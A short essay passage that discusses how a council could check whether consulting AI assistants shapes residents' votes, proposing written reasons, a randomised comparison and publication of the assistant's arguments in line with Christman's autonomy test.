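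Banning assistants would deprive people of useful help, and the council couldn't enforce a ban in their homes. It could instead ask residents to write down their weights and reasons before consulting an assistant. Naaman similarly writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for writing help. The council could also invite a random half of residents to answer without an assistant first, then compare their average with everyone else's. A difference wouldn't prove that the other half had chosen badly, because the assistant might have taught them something. But the council could publish the difference, along with the arguments the assistant had used, and let residents vote again. They would then vote knowing something about how their opinions had formed, as Christman's test requires.
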